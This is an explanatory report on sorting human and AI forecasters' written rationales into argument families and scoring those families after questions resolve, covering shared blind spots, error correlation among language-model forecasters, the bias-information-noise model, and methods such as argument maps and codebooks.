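# Grouping forecasts by their arguments and scoring the groups after the outcome is known

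## Why forecasts are grouped by their arguments

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence rather than by running a fixed statistical model. Each question has a deadline, such as whether a government will fall before June. In forecasting tournaments, many people answer the same questions and compete for accuracy, and AI systems now enter too. Many entrants also write a rationale, a few lines explaining why they chose their number. AI forecasters also produce a longer reasoning trace, which records their searches, reading and thinking.

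Tournament organisers have good methods for scoring numerical forecasts. Grouping forecasts by their arguments is an attempt to learn from the rationales as well. An analyst groups rationales that rely on the same consideration, base rate or causal story into argument families, then checks after the event which families went with accurate forecasts. The aim is to find a particular mistake that many forecasters share. Measuring how closely they agree cannot reveal such a mistake, because people who are wrong for the same reason agree just as closely as people who are right.

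### Six forecasts of about 80%

In an invented example, a forecasting platform asks whether a ceasefire signed by two armies will hold for 90 days. Six forecasters answer, and all say about 80%.

According to their rationales, four of the six forecasters looked up the same list of fifty past ceasefires, found that forty had lasted 90 days, and wrote down 80%. They used a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases (the comparison class). The fifth gave a causal story, an account of the steps by which an event would come about or be prevented: both armies are short of ammunition, winter is near, and neither gains by attacking before spring. The sixth pointed to speeches in which both leaders committed themselves to the truce. A reader who sees only the probabilities sees six people in agreement and may feel safe in relying on them, without knowing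 that four of them used the same list.

So the six forecasts rest on three arguments, and four of them share the same one. If something is wrong with the list, those four forecasts will err in the same direction, and averaging them won't cancel the error. The probabilities also don't show what should change each forecaster's mind. News of an ammunition delivery should move the fifth forecaster a lot and the four base-rate forecasters very little.

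AI forecasts can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of AI forecasts of the same event and kept the pairs that had reached the same conclusion. In the paper's example, two forecasts can both favour a bet on oil, one because world demand will keep growing and the other because demand will peak while supply shrinks faster.

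### Resolution, the Brier score and the crowd baseline

A question resolves when it gets its official answer, and forecasters call both the moment and the answer the resolution. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower is better. Suppose shelling resumes on day 41 and the question resolves as No. A forecast of 80% then scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the ceasefire had held, the same forecast would have scored 0.04.

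A score as bad as 0.64 can reflect a poor forecast or a hard question. Analysts therefore compare it with a crowd baseline, the combined forecast of others on the same question. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the median of the eleven forecasts that other people made just before, calculate its Brier score, and subtract the forecaster's own score. If that median was 70%, its score is 0.49, and each of the six is 0.15 worse than the crowd.

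Subtracting the crowd's score removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but it also removes any error that everyone shares. If the whole crowd had read the same list and also said 80%, the difference would be zero, and the relative score would not show the mistake. Finding common errors therefore requires the plain Brier score as well as the relative one.

An analyst also cannot tell from this one question which of the three arguments was best, because all six forecasters gave nearly the same forecast and earned nearly the same score. Comparing the arguments requires many questions on which they recur, and a formula for pooling the results.

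Waiting for the outcome is still worthwhile. When the six forecasters wrote their rationales, nobody could have known whether the truce would hold, so none of them could have succeeded by seeing the answer first. Karvetski and colleagues point out that most fields have no clear ground truth for whether a judgement was good. In those fields, readers have little to go on except how detailed or persuasive an explanation sounds.

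Another worry with AI forecasters is that their training data may already contain the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that this cannot happen on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, because its questions concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. A quicker alternative is pastcasting, which means forecasting a question that has already resolved, using only information from before it did. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers can give a bot a snapshot of old data, wipe its memory and rerun the same questions as often as they like. The results are reliable only if the snapshot contains no later information and the model has no memory of what happened next.

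### Convergence or a shared blind spot

The four forecasters who used base rates may agree because each reached the correct analysis. This kind of agreement is called convergence. Or they may agree because of a shared blind spot, a mistaken or missing consideration that pushes their errors in the same direction.

It can be hard to tell whether an overall rate is a sound forecast for a new case. Suppose 40 of 50 past ceasefires held, and a new ceasefire has no outside monitors. Of the past ceasefires, 40 had monitors and 10 did not. If monitors made no difference, and 32 of the monitored ceasefires and 8 of the others held, then 80% is a sound forecast for the new one. But if 36 of the monitored ceasefires held and only 4 of the others did, the overall rate is still 80%, while the record for ceasefires without monitors points to 40%.

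The forecasts and the wording of their rationales look the same in both cases. A single collapse does not show which case is true, because a sound forecast of 80% fails one time in five. An analyst would learn more from ten unmonitored ceasefires, all given an 80% chance of holding. About two should collapse if monitors make no difference, and about six if they do.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a real case that may be a blind spot of this sort. Year after year, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize) within the year, and AI has since solved one. They were possibly too low because good forecasters start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works well in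 almost every field but may fail in one where the past is a poor guide.

Some experts see no problem in a long list of wrong forecasts about AI. Forecasts given a 95% probability should be wrong one time in twenty, and since AI abilities tend to rise together, the misses may amount to one piece of bad luck counted many times. Whether these experts are right depends on how many independent tests the misses represent, and we can't tell that from the number of misses alone. The same doubt would apply to the ten ceasefires if they all belonged to one war.

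### Style, type of argument and specific claim

Whether two rationales belong in the same family depends on how similar the analyst requires them to be. Suppose two more forecasters join the ceasefire question. Both have noticed that shooting incidents have fallen every week since the signing, and both expect the fall to continue.

The two newcomers share a style of reasoning with the four who used the list, since all of them work from past data. But the newcomers use a different type of argument, because they extrapolate a trend. They also differ from each other in the specific claim on which the trend depends. One expects the shooting to keep falling because snow has closed the mountain passes, and the other because a neighbouring state is paying the militias to stay at home. An early thaw would undermine only the first rationale.

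A blind spot is usually a mistake in a specific claim. It is reasonable to use base rates and to reason from earlier ceasefires to a new one, but the four forecasters in the example also wrongly assumed, perhaps without ever writing it down, that a truce without monitors behaves like the average truce on the list.

Most studies so far have measured the style of forecasters' reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues had an AI model check 55,463 rationales for sixty patterns of reasoning. The rationales came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The researchers deliberately kept the patterns "content-general rather than topic-specific", so that one scheme would fit every question. A rationale counts as statistical reasoning if the forecaster forms a comparison class, uses basic statistics or builds a model. The model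 found statistical reasoning in 19% of rationales and causal reasoning in 77%. But the scheme would give the same credit for statistical reasoning to a forecaster with a well-chosen list of ceasefires and one with a badly chosen list.

Evidence from outside forecasting suggests that grouping people by their main argument alone can put together people with quite different reasons. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five AI models on the same public debates, and separated each essay's main argument from the sub-arguments that support it. Among human essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the sub-arguments had no close match in the other essays, compared with 9.1% for the AI models.

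A workable test for the finest level comes from Reber and colleagues, who treat two claims as the same when the same evidence would confirm or falsify both. The thaw in the ceasefire example is a test of this kind, and it puts the two newcomers in separate families.

### The rationale-shaped hole

Some practitioners complain that forecasting neglects rationales. Platforms store, average and rank the probabilities, but leave the reasoning in comment threads that few people read and nobody scores. An entrant with dozens of questions to answer is ranked only on their probabilities, so they have no incentive to write an argument that others could check or reuse. Readers who doubt the final probability then can't tell which facts or past cases it depends on.

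Karvetski and colleagues observe that researchers, too, have relied mostly on numeric data during a decade of progress in training forecasters, building teams and combining predictions. The company Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that leaders need "rationales, not just a single number", though it sells forecasts with rationales and so has an interest in the point. One reason for the neglect is that rationales are often short. They were optional in the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed, and even after the team excluded those under ten words, the median length was 35 words.

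AI forecasters add to the supply of written reasons because they can explain their forecasts at length for every question. They are also now roughly as accurate as top humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. That difference was well within chance, though professionals took the top four individual places. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute) found that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

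Accurate forecasters can still share their errors, and there are reasons to expect this of AI systems in particular. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) credits AI forecasters with the speed to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates. This is a strength, but it also means that many of them may rely on the same data. Some of the similarity also comes from how the systems are designed. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) has published the instructions that its 65 in-house bots share, which tell each bot that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. If an analyst found that reasoning in all 65 bots, the instructions would explain it.

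Kim and colleagues also found that models from different companies make similar arguments. In a typical newspaper debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% for models from five developers. Opinion essays are not forecasts, and bots that run their own news searches may differ in ways that essay-writing models do not. Even so, ten bots that agree may represent considerably fewer than ten independent opinions.

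### The procedure in five steps

1. **Collect.** The analyst gathers each probability with its rationale and its date, before the question resolves. A public example comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets out the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems on shared questions. One system made its forecasts on June 16 and another between July 7 and 27. Dates like these matter, since an argument can look better merely because its users had more news to read. So does copying, which makes one person's argument look like several people's; Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots for that reason.
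2. **Extract the arguments.** Each rationale comes down to a few claims, such as "forty of fifty past ceasefires lasted 90 days". One rationale may contain several.
3. **Group.** Rationales that rely on the same claim go into one argument family, whether people, software or both do the sorting.
4. **Freeze the groups before resolution.** Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Once the truce has collapsed, it is tempting to decide that one of the four base-rate forecasters had "really" been worried about monitors all along, and to move that rationale somewhere more flattering. A grouping with a date on it prevents this.
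5. **Score.** After resolution the analyst compares the families' accuracy, over as many questions as possible and with an allowance for difficulty.

No published study appears to run all five steps on forecasts from start to finish. The closest is by Reber and colleagues, who collected AI forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions before the events took place. They extracted the cruxes, which they define as sub-questions on which the forecasts disagree and whose answers could have changed the conclusion, and grouped different phrasings of the same crux together. They then used the groups to test whether a model can name its cruxes in advance. The cruxes that models predicted matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would, so an analyst cannot ask a model what the forecasters will argue about instead of collecting their forecasts.

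In that study, nine forecasts of one basketball game gave a median of 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still climbing, so families based on specific claims are likely to be small and slow to build up a record. A more serious problem for the present purpose is that a crux requires disagreement. If every forecast contains the same belief about monitors, that belief is not a crux, and a method that searches for differences will miss the shared blind spot. Finding it requires a record of what the rationales have in common, or of what none of them mentions.

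Outside forecasting, *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) links groups to outcomes. The method turns every sentence of a model's reasoning traces into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It then clusters the sentences and gives each cluster a correctness rate, the percentage of its sentences that come from traces with the right final answer. Every sentence in a trace with a wrong answer counts as part of a failed process, on the assumption that a single error invalidates the whole chain. That rule does not work for forecasts, because a rationale that gives an event an 80% chance may contain no error even if the event doesn't happen.

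## Studies of errors that forecasters share

Most research on shared errors uses only probabilities and outcomes, which are easier to collect than rationales. Researchers usually calculate the correlation between forecasters' errors over many questions. A correlation of 1 means that two forecasters' errors rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

### Three models and 568 questions

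In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model saw a question's title and background and, as instructed, gave a probability without an explanation, so there are no rationales to group. The models are older and had no news search, so the results may not carry over to current AI forecasters.

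An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the answer is Yes and +0.7 if it is No. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74. The mean of the three correlations was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 independent forecasters.

Since this was pastcasting, the models might have learned some answers in training. Spiro treated a question as leaked if all three models gave the right answer more than 95% probability. That removed 154 questions, and the mean correlation on the other 414 was 0.78. The check misses any answer that only one or two models remembered. Removing the 154 questions also could hardly have changed the correlation, because the errors on them were all near zero, close to the models' average error, and points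 near the average contribute little to a correlation.

All three models leaned towards Yes, with forecasts that were too high by an average of 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The correlation of 0.77 does not capture this lean, because a correlation ignores each model's average error. Some of the lean may reflect ignorance, because a forecaster who always says 50% will look biased towards Yes whenever fewer than half the questions resolve Yes. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a similar lean by asking five models for the probability of No as well as of Yes. Combining the two answers improved calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) for four of the five.

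Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' over the next few months (a correlation of 0.20), but both could have been moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models when the gap between them was 10 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so this result is weak evidence that the errors didn't spread. The paper's figures imply that a proper test would need about 1,300 questions, rather than the 500 or so that Spiro suggests.

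A second test compared the patterns of human and model bias across five topics. The correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro takes this to mean that the models had inherited human biases from their training data. However, each correlation rests on five points, one of the post-launch points is based on only six questions, and a change this large could easily have occurred by chance.

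### Both errors contain the outcome

Much of the 0.77 correlation could come from the way Spiro calculates errors rather than from the models making the same mistakes. Every forecaster's error is zero or negative when a question resolves Yes and zero or positive when it resolves No, so errors are correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

Suppose two people toss separate coins for every question and say 70% on heads and 30% on tails. Half the questions resolve Yes. If p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts and o is the outcome, the covariance of their errors (how far they vary together) is:

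Cov(p₁ − o, p₂ − o) = Cov(p₁, p₂) − Cov(p₁, o) − Cov(p₂, o) + Var(o)

The coins are independent of each other and of events, so the first three terms are zero. That leaves the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 when outcomes split evenly. The forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so each person's errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.04. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

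0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Two coin-tossers would thus have a higher error correlation than Spiro's models. The usual formula for the effective number of forecasters, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of forecasters and r their error correlation, would count three coin-tossers as 1.1 forecasters. (It gives 1.2 for Spiro's models, slightly less than the paper's 1.3.)

Real forecasters have some skill. In the invented pairs below, the forecasts are higher on average when the answer turns out to be Yes. They otherwise scatter independently, always with a variance of 0.04. The first pair are the coin-tossers.

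| Average forecast if Yes / if No | Brier score | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 65% / 35% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The two members of the middle pair share only some ability to tell Yes from No, yet the pair looks much like Spiro's models, which had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18. Spiro's models may well share more than that ability, but a raw error correlation of 0.77 is not enough to show that they do.

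Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing a 2014 paper on crowd judgement by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. The two figures may not be comparable. The last row shows that independent forecasters with this much scatter would need a Brier score of 0.05 to bring their error correlation down to 0.2. Even the combined Metaculus crowd did worse than that, scoring 0.084 on Spiro's questions. The human range may therefore come from a different kind of estimate or calculation. A fair comparison would need the same statistic for individual human forecasters on the same questions.

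### Taking the outcome out

A simple fix is to compare only questions with the same outcome. Among questions that all resolved No, or all resolved Yes, the outcome is constant, so the correlation between two forecasters' errors equals the correlation between their forecasts. All three invented pairs would then correctly have a correlation of zero.

A high correlation on this measure wouldn't prove that forecasters share a mistake, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that, among the questions that resolved No, half had looked like a 10% chance to anyone following the news and half had looked like 50%. Two well-informed forecasters would both say about 10% on the first half and about 50% on the second. If each forecast also included independent random error with a variance of 0.01, the two sets of forecasts would have a correlation of 0.8, even though both forecasters had read the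 evidence correctly.

Subtracting the crowd's forecast from each bot's forecast removes most of the effect of evidence that everyone has seen. If the crowd's forecast is 30% and two bots' forecasts are 45% and 50%, the bots differ from the crowd by +15 and +20 points. Correlating these differences over many questions shows whether the bots tend to depart from the crowd in the same direction. This calculation doesn't use the outcomes. Once the outcomes are known, an analyst can use Brier scores to check whether the bots or the crowd did better on questions where both bots departed in the same direction.

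The baseline should exclude the forecasters under study and date from the same moment as their forecasts. Yang and colleagues point out that an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly certain a few hours before it resolves. The crowd's errors also create a smaller version of the original problem, since they enter both forecasters' departures from the baseline. If the crowd's errors have a variance of 0.01 and the forecasters' independent errors have a variance of 0.04, the departures will correlate at 0.2 from this alone. As with relative Brier scores, any mistake that the forecasters share with the crowd drops out.

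### Hard questions or shared mistakes

Studies of language models outside forecasting face the same difficulty. They mostly use multiple-choice tests, which have the advantage that two models can pick different wrong answers. When a forecasting question resolves No, forecasters can only be wrong by giving too high a probability.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a harder test, whose questions usually had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated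 connection between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. These are probably part of the explanation, but a majority vote can also do worse than the best model because weaker models outnumber it.

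Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one. For each pair of models and each question, it estimates from all the other models' answers how often wrong answers coincide. A wrong option that nearly every model picks therefore raises the expected agreement, and only agreement above that level counts as unusual.

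Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimate each question's difficulty directly, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts a model's chance of answering correctly from its ability and the question's difficulty. They count agreement beyond this prediction as excess correlation. On data from the same two tests that Kim, Garg and colleagues used, allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation and made some of it slightly negative.

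A second experiment showed that the method can hide shared mistakes, so this result may understate the errors that the models had in common beyond those on hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation almost vanished, because questions that all of them missed looked like hard questions. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

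The ceasefire example has the same problem. If every forecaster in the data ignored the lack of monitors, unmonitored ceasefires would look hard to forecast. An analyst could recognise the mistake only by including forecasters who had thought about monitors. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend using a varied set of models and questions, and checking whether the result holds with a different baseline. They add that it is still unclear what baseline would suit free-form text, which includes rationales.

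### Different forecasts from the same information

Models can also differ more than you would expect from their error correlations. Prophet Arena, the forecasting test that Yang and colleagues built, gives every model the same news summaries and prediction-market prices, but the models often gave different probabilities. The researchers measured the difference between two sets of forecasts by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, two models from the same family, were on average 0.43 apart, the second-largest distance of any pair. Versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning were closer together.

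For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning, with 20% for a draw and 10% for Al Hilal. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%, 13% and 8%. These forecasts are about 0.12 apart. Both rationales mention Madrid's line-up problems, its new coach and the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. GPT-4o lowered Madrid's chances because of the first two, while Gemini gave more weight to the injury and the gap in quality. The two models reached different numbers by weighing much the same considerations differently.

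These results are compatible with Spiro's. If Madrid had failed to win, the two models' errors on a Madrid victory would have been +0.70 and +0.79, both large and in the same direction. If one model's forecasts were always 20 points higher than another's, their errors would correlate perfectly even though the forecasts never matched.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models reason about events "in fundamentally different ways". The distances alone don't establish that, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Comparing two runs of each model would show how much distance to expect from chance.

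### Bias, information and noise

The BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) takes a more detailed approach, dividing forecast error into parts. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in someone's forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

They illustrate this with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no further knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is all information. A second forecaster also sees the first toss but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 60% or 0%. Those forecasts average 30%, so they have an upward bias. A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated coin's toss for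 the first toss. Those forecasts are also 50% or 0% and average the correct 25%, but their variation is all noise.

For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. Both follow a normal distribution, and Z* has a variance of 1. The three parts are then:

- Bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]
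- Information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- Noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them. Estimating bias, information and noise requires forecasts of many events with known outcomes, and the estimates depend on the assumption of normal distributions.

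Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the intelligence-sponsored tournaments that Karvetski and colleagues also drew on. Training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting the most talented all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of training designed to reduce bias. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging of forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it leaves shared biases in place.

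Forecasters with the same Brier score can have different kinds of error. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model with different scoring rules as the reward and tested them on 965 new questions. The copies trained on the Brier score and on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident misses more heavily, both ended with Brier scores of about 0.165. The Brier-trained copy had gained more information, while the log-trained copy had lost more noise. This difference held when the team repeated the training with three random starting points, though only for that one base model.

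A blind spot that forecasters share can show up as bias or as missing information, depending on the mix of questions. In the earlier example of fifty ceasefires, 36 of the 40 with monitors held, but only 4 of the 10 without monitors did. Forecasters who ignore monitors and say 80% every time have no overall bias, because exactly 80% held, and no noise, because their forecasts never vary. All their avoidable error counts as missing information. If the tournament had asked only about the ten unmonitored ceasefires, the same forecasts would show a large upward bias.

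The BIN model also would not show which argument produced the forecasts. Suppose a second group of forecasters never looked at the list and said 80% each time because they trusted the leaders' speeches. Their probabilities would match the first group's on every question, so every correlation, Brier score and BIN estimate would be the same. An analyst would have to read the rationales to learn that the first group needs a better comparison class and the second needs to give speeches less weight.

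## How rationales are sorted into argument families

A large tournament produces tens of thousands of rationales, many with several arguments each, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding when two rationales rely on the same argument.

Researchers sort rationales into argument families in four main ways. They draw each rationale as a map of claims, check it against a list of patterns, cluster similar texts with an algorithm, or extract the separate arguments and merge those that match. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from debate essays and from AI models solving maths and science problems, so it may not fully apply to forecasts.

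Suppose a ninth forecaster joins the ceasefire question and writes:

> Forty of the fifty past ceasefires on my list lasted 90 days, so I start at 80%. Both armies are short of ammunition, so an early attack is unlikely. Some commanders reject the truce, but they control few troops. I'm staying at 80%.

This rationale combines the list that four earlier forecasters used with another forecaster's story about ammunition. It also raises an objection and answers it.

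### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram in which each claim is a node, and a link joins two claims if one supports or attacks the other. To draw one, an analyst splits the text into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. "They control few troops" becomes "the commanders who reject the truce control few troops". The analyst then adds the links:

| Claim | Link |
|---|---|
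| A. Forty of fifty past ceasefires lasted 90 days | supports the 80% forecast |
| B. Both armies are short of ammunition | supports C |
| C. An early attack is unlikely | supports the 80% forecast |
| D. Some commanders reject the truce | attacks the 80% forecast |
| E. Those commanders control few troops | attacks D |

Claim E is that even if some commanders reject the truce, this doesn't matter much. A more detailed map would show E as an objection to the link between D and the forecast, rather than to D itself.

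*FORECAST2023* (Górska, Lawrence and Reed, 2024) presents 120 such maps, built from rationales in a geopolitical forecasting competition with 537 participants. The researchers sampled rationales at random, limiting how many could come from one question or one person. The maps cover 205 rationales on 100 questions, because each map includes the forecaster's updates, which were common.

A program mapped the question, the possible outcomes and the probabilities, which follow a fixed format. Eleven trained analysts mapped the reasoning, and a second analyst reviewed each map. Their scheme has three kinds of link between claims: inference (one claim supports another), conflict (one attacks another) and rephrase (one restates another). It also labels what the writer is doing in each passage, which separates a possible answer, such as "the truce will hold", from a forecaster's assertion that it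 will.

One of the mapped forecasts gave a 5% chance that Emmanuel Macron would suffer a significant leadership disruption between April and November 2019. The forecaster mentioned the yellow-vest protests, which the map marks as conflicting with the forecast. The claim that the protests would not remove Macron from office supports the forecast, and a chain of further claims supports that claim. Macron's mistakes count against the forecast, but his partial recovery in popularity rebuts that objection.

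These links have no weights, which is a drawback for forecasting. The protests may be why the forecaster chose 5% rather than 1%, but the map shows only that they conflict with the forecast. In the ceasefire example, the ammunition shortage may have pushed the forecast up to 85% before the rebellious commanders brought it back to 80%, but the map would look the same if neither had moved it.

Support links within the reasoning outnumbered conflict links by 968 to 74, so most of these forecasters gave reasons for their answer and seldom wrote down any against it.

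To test whether the maps were repeatable, other analysts redrew 15 of them. The agreement score was 0.78 on a measure that combines how the analysts divided the text and which links they drew. The measure builds on kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Fifteen maps are a small sample, and a second analyst reviewed each redrawn map, so one person working alone might be less consistent.

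Górska and colleagues left the link between argument structure and accuracy to future work. Their collection is also unsuitable for sorting arguments about particular events into families. It has 120 maps for 100 questions, so most questions have arguments from only one or two forecasters. Even with more maps, someone would have to decide whether claims in different maps are the same.

### Maps of AI reasoning traces

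AI reasoning traces need a richer scheme, because they include plans, checks and abandoned lines of thought. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines eight types of step, such as fact, assumption and planning, and fourteen types of link, such as support and attack. Pairs of annotators labelled 31 traces and agreed closely, scoring above 0.88 on a scale similar to kappa's. But the annotators started from the same division of the text into steps, which removed one source of disagreement.

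Language models then mapped 1,260 traces from maths, science and debate questions. On the traces that people had labelled, the best models identified step types more reliably (an F1 of 0.865) than links between steps (0.646). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses items or reports ones that aren't there.

The most useful feature of these maps for sorting forecasts is that an analyst can follow the links to the final answer. On the maths and science questions, 79.6% of the reasoning models' mistaken steps had no connection to the conclusion, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. A forecasting trace might likewise contain a paragraph on the lack of monitors that is never taken up again. A keyword search would count that forecast among those that took monitors into account, whereas a map would show that the paragraph had no link to the final answer.

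The maps describe the text but may not describe the computation that produced it. Lee and colleagues blocked the model's access to an earlier step and measured how much the wording of a later step changed. This measure predicted the maps' links barely better than choosing the nearest steps did.

Step and link types also show a claim's role but not its content. Claims A and B in the ceasefire map could both be facts that support an inference, although one concerns past truces and the other ammunition. Lee and colleagues found that trace structure differed more between tasks than between models. Two AI forecasts with the same structure may therefore have nothing else in common except that both answer a forecasting question.

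*TRACE* (Toulmin-based Reasoning Assessment through Constructive Elements) turns such roles into a score. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments. In that account, data support a claim by way of a warrant, which is the reason why the data bear on the claim. In the ceasefire example:

- **Data:** forty of fifty past ceasefires lasted 90 days.
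- **Warrant:** this ceasefire resembles the ones on the list.
- **Claim:** this ceasefire has an 80% chance of lasting 90 days.

The possible blind spot about monitors is in the warrant, which the ninth forecaster never wrote down. Warrants are also the hardest part to detect automatically. Kim and Yang trained a small model to label sentences with eight roles, and it did worst on warrants, with an F1 of 0.547 against an average of 0.666. Human annotators agreed only moderately well on the labels (a kappa of 0.672).

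The score combines two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V is the average quality of the sentences. Each sentence gets a number from 0 to 1 according to how well its labels match a list of approved combinations. C measures the transitions between neighbouring sentences:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

Moving from data to a claim is a good transition. Moving from self-monitoring ("let me check that") to a hedge is a bad one.

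Across 273 model-benchmark pairs, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. Benchmark difficulty could explain much of this, because a hard benchmark may lower accuracy and make the reasoning more hesitant. When Kim and Yang compared correct with incorrect answers within six subject areas, the average scores differed by only 0.04 to 0.07.

The scoring rules are also a poor fit for forecasting. A claim gets full marks if it is stated plainly but half marks if it is qualified, so a forecaster would lose points for writing that the truce will "probably" hold. Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score well. All five forecasters who used the list could therefore get high scores even if the list was a poor guide.

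### Codebooks

A codebook is a list of patterns with a definition of each, which researchers write before they label the texts. Coders, either people or a language model, then mark which patterns each rationale contains. A codebook for the ceasefire question might have these entries:

- uses the survival rate of past ceasefires
- cites a shortage of troops, weapons or money
- cites public promises by the leaders
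- cites a faction that opposes the truce

The ninth rationale matches every entry except the one about promises. The sixty general patterns that Karvetski and colleagues used are also a codebook, but argument families need entries as specific as those above. The analyst therefore has to write new entries for each question or group of similar questions.

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to break hard logic problems into easier parts by choosing a variable to split on. In each trace, the model explains its choice in one to three sentences. Another language model classified 388 traces using a codebook of twelve strategies, marking all that applied and naming the main one. The most common strategy, counting how often each variable occurs, appeared in 73.5% of traces. Each trace had 2.2 strategies on average.

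Two human experts also chose the main strategy for 50 of the traces. The language model agreed with each expert (kappa 0.45 and 0.48) at least as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.37). The model's instructions included five worked examples on which the experts had agreed, which may have helped.

Erata and colleagues attribute the modest agreement to traces that use several strategies at once. Coders would disagree about the ninth forecaster's rationale for the same reason. One might choose the base rate as the main argument because it comes first and gives the number, and another might choose the ammunition shortage because it explains why the truce should hold. An analyst can avoid much of this disagreement by recording every argument in a rationale instead of asking coders to pick a main one.

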